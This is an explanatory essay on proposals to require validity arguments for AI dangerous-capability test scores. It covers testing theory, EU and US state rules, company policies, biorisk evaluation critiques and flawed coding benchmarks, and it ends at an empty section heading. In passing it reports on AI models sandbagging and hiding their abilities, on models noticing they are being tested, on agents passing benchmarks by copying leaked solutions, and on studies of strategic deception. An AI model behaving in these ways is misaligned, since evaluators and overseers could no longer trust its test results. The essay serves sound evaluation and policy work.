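# Objections to requiring validity arguments for AI test scores

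## What a validity argument is and where AI scores trigger duties

A validity argument is a written chain of reasoning, with its evidence and assumptions, from a test score to the conclusion or decision based on it. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea for exams. It has reached AI because companies and some governments now use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Some researchers want developers or regulators to write down why a given score supports the decision, but critics think this requirement would do more harm than good.

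Suppose a company tests a new model on 200 written questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in biology. Its safety policy calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches 60 percent. The model answers 116 questions correctly, a score of 58 percent, and the company concludes that it can release the model without them. The company's real worry is the model's skill at helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testing theory calls an underlying ability of this kind the construct. Nobody can safely test that skill directly, so the questions serve as a proxy task, or safe substitute. The score also depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (further training on examples) that the testers use to bring out the model's full ability. The 60 percent line is a threshold, a level of capability or score at which a legal duty or company safeguard begins to apply.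 When the company announces that its model is below the threshold, it makes a threshold claim, which a validity argument has to support because the score alone does not.

### From a score to a decision in four steps

The argument-based approach to validity is mainly the work of Michael Kane, who set it out in a 2006 handbook chapter, according to *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* by NCIEA, a US non-profit that advises on school testing. Its roots go back at least to Lee Cronbach's work in the 1970s, and Samuel Messick supplied much of the theory. Messick held that validity is a property of what people conclude from scores and how they use them, so a reading test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in a class but useless for choosing pilots. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI evaluation in *Measurement to Meaning*. They concede that not everyone shares it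 (Denny Borsboom and colleagues have argued that validity is a property of the test itself), but the main professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse it.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides validation into two stages. Testers first state the claims and assumptions behind the decision they want to make. They then check those assumptions and organise the evidence into an argument. The claims fall into four steps, which Kane calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

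Scoring turns a performance into a number. In the biology case, the developer has to show that the answer key is right and that the graders applied it properly. Refusals can distort the score. If safety training led the model to decline 30 of the 200 questions and the graders marked each refusal as wrong, the model got 116 of the 170 questions it attempted, which is 68 percent and well over the threshold.

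Generalisation is the inference from that number to the model's ability on similar tasks. A different 200 questions would have given a somewhat different result. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of a 58 percent score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 65 percent, a range that includes the threshold. Elicitation also matters at this step, since the same model may do much better with ten attempts and a search tool than with one attempt and no search tool.

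The extrapolation step concerns whether test performance carries over to the real world, such as whether a model that answers written questions well can also coach a novice through months of practical work. Evidence could come from a test that imitates the danger more closely. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one design in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. A developer who had run such a study on several models could check whether scores on the cheaper written test track the study's results.

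The last step, implications, goes from the model's ability to a decision about safeguards. The argument has to include the reason for setting the threshold at 60 percent rather than 50, which might be that expert biologists score about 60. It also has to weigh two possible mistakes. Unneeded safeguards annoy some legitimate users, while missing safeguards might help someone kill people. A developer who takes the second mistake seriously will set a lower threshold or require scores to fall further below it before going without safeguards.

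How much evidence a validity argument needs depends on how far the conclusion goes beyond what was tested. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert takes far more support than concluding that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They add that a test too weak for the larger claim may still be good enough for a smaller one. In the biology case, the company could safely say that its model answers somewhat more than half of such questions, but it would have to defend any conclusion about weapons drawn from that result.

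The likely errors also depend on whether a company claims a low score or a high one. If it says its model falls below a line, the score may be too low because of refusals, poor prompts, too few attempts, or sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A high score may be inflated, for instance because test questions leaked into the training data. Safety decisions rely mostly on claims that a model falls below a line. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper limits on the risk. Easy tests work well for this, because if a dangerous task requires the ability to do an easy one, failing the easy one is strong evidence that a model can't do the dangerous one. Passing the easy one proves little, and as the post's title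 suggests, strong models now pass most of the easy tests.

### How a safety case differs

Engineers in hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case may include several validity arguments, each defending an interpretation of a score. But a good validity argument might also conclude that a model is dangerous, which would support a threshold claim and defeat the safety case.

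In nuclear regulation, too, validation is only one part of a larger argument, in this case that a plant is safe. Operators use computer calculations to predict how a plant will behave. Guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes verifying such a method (checking that the software does what its designers intended) from validating it (checking that it can reproduce the facility's behaviour under the relevant conditions). ONR calls validation the more complex task and concentrates on it. Validation in this sense closely resembles Kane's extrapolation step.

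How much the validity argument matters depends on the kind of safety case. When a developer argues that its model is too weak to do serious harm, the case rests almost entirely on capability tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this in the case of sabotage by AI systems, where the early argument may be simple and rely heavily on the limits of what the models can do. Once a model is plainly capable, the developer has to argue from safeguards, and the main question becomes what tests of those safeguards mean instead of what a biology score means.

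In a risk report, a developer states how high it judges the risk to be, without having to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misaligned models (models that pursue ends their developers did not intend), with eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, under a core argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Any test cited for that claim needs an account of what it measures. One limitation Anthropic lists for the section is that models may notice they are being evaluated more often than it believes.

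### Scores and evaluations in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Article 51 attaches these duties to models with "systemic risk", chiefly those with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Regulators may use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, as evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this provision as a reason to care about validity, since a classification based on benchmarks that miss the real risk could create a false sense of security. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Because operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure, this cruder trigger probably decides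 most cases in practice. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may submit substantiated arguments that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, but the Act does not prescribe their form.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must assess and reduce the risks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

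Independent experts drafted a separate code of practice that gives the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a voluntary tool, adequate for showing compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how test results lead to decisions. For each major risk, a signatory defines tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one above the model's present level. The signatory then explains in writing how it uses the tiers and why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin, which must allow for, among other things, testers failing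 to bring out everything the model can do.

The evaluations behind these decisions must have three qualities. Internal validity means results are as accurate as the test setting allows and free of methodological flaws. Signatories can show it by, for example, using large enough samples or keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means a result can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. When eliciting the model's abilities, signatories must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it, and must minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities.

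In terms of Kane's four steps, internal validity covers scoring and part of generalisation, reproducibility supports both, and external validity corresponds to extrapolation. The written justification of the tiers partly covers the final step. But the Code does not require signatories to join these pieces into one argument about one threshold claim. Its glossary has no entry for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Judging by the text alone, the requirement for external validity is not very demanding. A signatory may meet it by, for instance, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which is useful but does not show whether the differences matter.

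The Code's other large writing task is a report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market. A signatory has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification is closer to a safety case than to a validity argument, but the report also includes evidence that an outside reader could use to build the missing parts of a validity argument: how the testers elicited and scored the model, how its scores compare with human ones, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

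One provision of the Code closely resembles the biology case at the start, because benchmark scores directly help to reduce a signatory's duties. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model if, among other conditions, its scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. That status reduces several duties. For example, the signatory no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release for that risk. The signatory must still justify in its report how the model meets the conditions, leave a margin for measurement error, and have no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the risk has materially grown.

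### California and New York

The two main American state laws leave far more to the developer. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and how they assess models against them. They must also publish summaries of those assessments and their results with each new frontier model. The developer picks the thresholds and the tests. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but poorly supported claim about a threshold might well be allowed. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its scaling policy. The law's implementation is still under discussion. The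 web page for Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) lists a September 2026 response in which the scholars Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan gave California's Department of Technology recommendations on how to carry out the law's transparency requirements.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

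As of December 2026, neither these laws nor the EU Code requires a full validity argument. The Code comes closest, because signatories must meet quality standards for their tests and give written reasons for their decisions. California and New York require developers to disclose their methods but not to show that those methods measure the right thing. In 2025, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) urged policymakers to ask exactly what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Proposals to require answers to such questions go beyond current rules.

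### Anthropic's move from fixed lines to argued cases

Scores also trigger safeguards under company policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several developers have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Anthropic has the best-documented history because it keeps a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

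The first version, from September 2023, worked much like the fixed line in the biology case. Anthropic specified evaluations in advance, along with details such as using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It made the change because tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before the real danger point, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also admitted that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

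In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in any specific detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Its recommendations therefore call for a "strong argument" instead. At the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon, for instance, a developer should argue strongly that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet all of them alone. It does promise a regular risk report with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning on whether it has crossed the thresholds.

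Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research does not use a score. One way to cross it is a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly owes much to automation. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No test of a single model could establish that. The July revision changed the definition again, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to turn into something observable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026 the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected of future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest model,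 Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the company's research as a whole. An outsider checking the November decision would have to evaluate the company's reasoning, because there is no cut-off to look up.

A developer can also take precautions without settling the question. In August 2026, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic said it was now acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. A company that takes precautions anyway has much less to prove about its test scores than one that wants to go without them.

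Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in its approach, which is that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ widely from another's. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to judge the arguments, by law or, in the short run, through voluntary bodies. A limit on a single number would be easier to enforce, but a dispute in late 2026 shows why Anthropic distrusts one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by reward to solve problems and write code. That post concerns the pace of development, not the scaling policy,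 but its objection is about whether loss measures the right construct. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss figure look worse with almost no harm to the model, and proposes tracking several other measures alongside it, such as overall capability after training and the ability to evade monitoring.

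Developers can game arguments too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a limit on loss, but think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete metric.

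## How a required argument can catch unsupported threshold claims

Supporters of a requirement accept that developers can write bad arguments, but they think a bad argument is easier to challenge than a score with no argument. A company that reports a score of 58 percent against a threshold of 60 is making several assumptions about its test, and outsiders can hardly dispute them if the company never states them. If a regulator required the company to state its assumptions, a reviewer could check each one for evidence.

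### Assumptions a developer would have to defend

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, turn this idea into a proposal for regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. In the testing process they describe, a developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for them, tries to get the model to do the tasks, and holds the model back if it succeeds. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. They want the developer to state and justify the assumptions behind that conclusion, and they name three for existing models.

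One assumption is complete threat modeling, meaning that the developer has thought of every route to harm that matters. For misuse by people, the developer has to find every route that malicious actors would find. This may be possible with enough expert help, though it gets harder if they work for a government. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, since the model may find routes that no human has considered.

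Proxy validity requires the proxy task to be a necessary step towards the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the proxy must also fail at the dangerous task. The inference doesn't hold if there is an unexpected way around the proxy. Evaluators who understand the threat as well as the attackers do might be able to justify a proxy for human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify one for autonomous models, which might do harm by methods that don't depend on the tested skill.

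The developer must also show that its elicitation was adequate. For misuse, evaluators can give themselves an advantage over the public by fine-tuning and testing a version without safety training, while ordinary users get only monitored access. For risks from a model acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. They can't be sure they have, because the model may be deliberately underperforming or unknown prompting methods may work better.

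Developers also use today's tests to predict tomorrow's models, and the list has seven more entries for this use. The usual plan is to watch for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them. This works only if the precursors are prerequisites and appear early enough for testers to catch. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can rigorously justify such an ordering at present, though some orderings seem safe to assume. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with hidden back doors. Nor can anyone reliably predict how much extra computing power separates a precursor from the dangerous ability. Forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but in 2024 they had none, and there may not be many generations of models left to build one.

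Under this proposal, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would help attackers. Third-party experts would judge the justifications. If an assumption lacked support, the developer could still run and report the test but could not cite it as evidence of safety. Regulators could also halt development when justifications fall short, though this form of precaution has its own problems.

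Others have since made parts of the same case. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, also published by MIRI, argue that a test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but that several company frameworks treat it as an upper bound. They invite the companies to show their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task.

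If nobody can justify the assumptions about autonomous models, every developer fails that part of the review, and a regulator can't use it to tell which developers are careful. The proposal is more useful for misuse, where Barnett and Thiergart think a developer with enough expertise and the right kind of access could justify all three assumptions about an existing model. A reviewer could then tell which developers had done this work.

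### The Validity Case and its four findings

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a more detailed document called a Validity Case. It covers inferences that AI systems make about people, in areas such as hiring, health care and legal advice, and does not cover weapons. Mukundan and colleagues base it on a 2017 privacy judgment of India's Supreme Court, which they extend from the collection of personal data to the conclusions that institutions draw from it.

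Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer who wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model has a good record on past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Mukundan and colleagues separate three claims: that the model predicts retention, that a low score reveals character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The model's record supports only the first claim, and only for people like those the employer hired before.

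The institution answers seven questions, most of which also apply to a threshold claim. The table lists shortened versions of the questions, and its last column adapts them to a biology test.

| Question in the Validity Case | The employer's problem | A biology threshold claim |
|---|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Retention, or diligence? | Biology knowledge, or help in the laboratory? |
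| Do the observations support that meaning? | Leaving a job may reflect bad working conditions | Refusals may lower the score |
| What could undermine the inference? | Past managers' choices shaped the data | Poor elicitation, leaked questions |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | New applicants differ from past employees | Misusers may have better tools than testers |
| What reliance is justified? | Perhaps a human-reviewed forecast | Perhaps release with safeguards |
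| Who must answer a challenge? | The employer, the vendor and an assessor | The developer and an outside reviewer |
| When must reliance change? | The job or the applicants change | A new tool or prompting method appears |

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim lacks a defensible meaning or a sound way of measuring it, the institution has to reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but lacks enough evidence, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or delay it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution can proceed with restrictions and monitoring. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution has to stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence, and it could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the new applicants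 and about the policy itself.

This is more informative than a pass or a fail, and it transfers well to AI thresholds with one important change. In both hiring and AI testing, whoever relies on an inference has to justify it. In hiring, Mukundan and colleagues insist that uncertainty must not count as proof of a bad quality in a person, so doubt about the score protects the applicant. But when a developer uses a low score to go without safeguards, doubt about the score is a reason to keep the safeguards.

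Mukundan and colleagues call the Validity Case a proposal whose effectiveness still needs testing, and write that a completed template "alone provides no assurance". They want an assessor who is competent and independent enough to check whether the evidence supports the use, and they say that producing more documentation would not show that decisions had improved.

### An invented example: 42 correct answers out of 100

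A hypothetical company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50 on a test of 100 written biology questions. The company chose that score to mark the point at which a model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Its new model answers 42 questions correctly, and the company announces that the model is below the threshold.

The claim first fails at generalisation, the step from this set of questions to similar ones. A reviewer needs only the score and the number of questions to calculate the standard error, which is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. This gives a 95 percent interval from about 32 to 52, which includes the 50 percent line. A model whose true rate was exactly 50 percent would score 42 or lower about one time in fifteen. If the company had used 150 questions and got the same 42 percent, the top of the interval would have fallen just below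 50.

Suppose a second team gives the same model a search tool and lets it make several attempts at each question before choosing its best answer. It scores 58. The interval around the new score, from about 48 to 68, still includes the threshold, but the best estimate is now above it. The 42 was an accurate measure of the model with one attempt and no tools. The error was treating it as a measure of what the model could do for someone trying hard to misuse it. A written argument would have required the company to describe its elicitation and explain why it was good enough, and a reviewer who read "one attempt, no tools" could have objected. But only a new test could show that the search tool and extra attempts would raise the score by 16 points.

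Even a score of 58 doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the questions test knowledge and the threshold concerns laboratory help. Extrapolating from one to the other can mislead in either direction. A model that recalls textbook facts may be useless to a novice whose cell culture keeps dying, while a model with gaps in its textbook knowledge might still spot the mistake in a photograph of the culture. If so, a model could be dangerous without doing well on the written questions, and a low score would not be the evidence of safety that the company needs.

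The total also doesn't show how the model did on hard questions. A model that gets 42 easy questions right and every hard one wrong can have the same total as a model that misses some easy ones and solves a third of the hardest. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes one way to deal with this. Irregular groups its tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10 percent. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but the result still keeps some information about difficulty.

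An assessor could use the four findings to identify specific problems with the company's claims. The original evidence does not adequately support the claim that the model scores below 50, and the rerun contradicts it, at least for users with tools. No sound measurement supports the claim about laboratory help, so the company would need a different test. The company could still truthfully say that the model answers between a third and a half of such questions with one attempt and no tools, but that does not justify going without safeguards.

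Even so, a company that never tried the search tool could write an honest document about the figure of 42. The document would show a reviewer where to look, but someone would still have to do the checking. Published cases differ a good deal on this point.

### Biological and cyber tests

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already outperformed human experts on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg think a low score on such a benchmark is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. The companies described most of the other tests in too little detail for readers to tell what they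 measured. Ho and Berg found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they ran biological-risk tests.

Ho and Berg give the example of a threshold that makes little sense as published. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with help from its model Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. It set a level of concern at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25 percent, which puts the threshold at 125 percent. Ho and Berg allow that this could be sensible if the scale ran past 100, but Anthropic did not publish the range. A required argument would very probably have caught the problem, because the company would have had to explain what a score at the threshold meant. Instead, outside readers noticed it from the few numbers they had.

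Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on stronger safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could not clearly rule out the danger, and weak tests are enough to support that. Its claim about the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed much more evidence. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Anthropic declared Sonnet 4 below the thresholds of concern without saying how it decided this or which of its many tests the decision depended on. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biological tests and was close to the ceiling on the fourth. It then concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices, without explaining why those results did not already show that ability.

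A written requirement is best at catching missing explanations of this kind, since a reviewer can spot them without running any tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required detail, but the write-up of any single test generally met far fewer. No report described elicitation fully. None stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and without that statement a company could keep its threshold claim whatever the model scored.

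In its Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The comparison is rough because one of the human scores came from a harder version of its test. Even so, DeepMind had concluded that the model lacked dangerous chemical and biological abilities, so it needed to explain why a model that does as well as experts on these tests would still be safe.

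These reviews cover only public reports, and companies share further details with government testing institutes. A company may have a good argument that it hasn't published. That weakens the charge that developers reasoned badly, though outsiders still couldn't check their reasoning.

Poor elicitation is harder to catch on paper. AI Lab Watch reports that when other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's result on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests did not support that conclusion. A description of Meta's method might have made a reviewer suspicious, but it took a rerun to show the size of the error. Google DeepMind caught a similar error itself. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, giving the model one attempt, and later recalculated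 the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Having to justify the single attempt could well have led it to correct the score sooner.

Safety training can make test scores misleading, just as weak prompting can. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper on standards for EU evaluations, points out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning. A written argument should have been enough to catch this, because anyone who had to state the assumption that users would leave the safeguards in place would have seen that it was false for a model whose weights people can download.

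Paperwork would probably have missed a problem with how OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Using a format with a single correct choice, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, apparently showing no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct choice. When SecureBio ran both models in that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues note that SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have declared a departure from it. The identical scores might have made a careful reviewer wonder whether the test had hit its ceiling, but the new run settled the question.

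*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends more precise threat models and better-controlled experiments, and warns against relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigor. Supporters can take this as a reason to require a validity argument wherever a test has legal force, though critics could equally take it as a reason not to give such tests legal force yet.

### Weak benchmarks and rare harms

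Benchmarking in general has the same gaps. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), experts in machine learning and language processing examined 445 articles about language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They found that only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. A required argument would make this omission easy to catch, since a reviewer can check for an interval in seconds.

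Other flaws show up only when somebody runs the test in an unusual way. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Seven of the benchmarks had flawed tasks. In one airline-booking test, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. A test designer might write pages about how realistic the bookings are without discovering this, but would find it in an afternoon by running an agent that does nothing. A useful rule would therefore specifically require that run.

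Caban also argues that errors multiply. If 30 percent of the valid signal is lost in writing the tasks, 20 percent in simulating the users and 25 percent in marking, what remains is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Caban presents this only as a rough bound, and validity can't really be multiplied this way. The practical point still holds, because evidence that the marking is accurate doesn't make up for a bad set of tasks. A validity argument therefore has to cover each stage.

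A simple calculation can show in advance that a test is too small to support a claim about rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model causes a certain harm in 1 percent of conversations. The chance that 300 independent tests all come out clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a clean result is 99.7 percent, almost the same as for a harmless model. A tester would need around 300,000 trials for the same confidence. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer who had to include this calculation could not honestly present a few hundred clean answers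 as proof that rare harms are absent.

For some risks, the best available argument may be an admission that the evidence is weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. Three of them separately scored every study using the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues. No study had high external validity, so none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would itself be irresponsible. They add that missing evidence doesn't make the risk unlikely, and they studied models only up to mid-2025. For these risks, every developer would fail a rule that required strong evidence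 of safety and pass one that treated missing evidence as evidence of safety.

### The withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

The best-documented failure concerns SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that passed review. This met what a validity argument would have required at that stage.

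OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Most of the flawed tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that nobody had requested. That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If a model could solve none of them without leaked answers, its highest score without such answers would be about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. While these flaws lowered scores, leaked answers raised them. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the official fixes or the exact wording of problems, so it had seen them in training. OpenAI stopped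 reporting results on the benchmark, which it had used to help track progress under its own safety framework.

A validity argument written in 2024 would have cited the three reviewers per problem and looked strong, but it would not have caught the flaws. They became visible when models got good enough for the remaining failures to look suspicious, so the argument would have needed to commit OpenAI to a new audit once scores stopped rising.

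The events that followed are better evidence for the supporters. OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its announcement gave evidence that fewer answers had leaked, but none on whether the new tests accepted correct solutions, even though OpenAI had just found that the old tests rejected them. Any reviewer with a list of the four steps would have seen that evidence for the scoring step was missing. A day later, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to check, and one would have failed any correct solution because its expected answers came from a version of the software that still had the bug. A commenter audited the whole set, judged 15 to 24 percent of the problems unsolvable, and told the maintainers, who did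 not reply.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had also dropped SWE-Bench Pro by the time OpenAI changed its position, after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats this as a general problem, since an agent that finds an answer by a shortcut gets the same score as one that solves the task honestly, and the difference shows only in the record of its steps.

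OpenAI eventually did the audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as possibly broken, and software agents and experienced engineers then reviewed those 286 in parallel. The agents' review, which ended with a researcher's judgment, found 200 broken, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public problems were broken, withdrew its recommendation, and acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Outsiders had pointed out the problem months earlier, without any required document, because anyone could inspect the public benchmark. Nobody outside could have done the same for a private test of weapons knowledge.

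### Physics answers that were right after all

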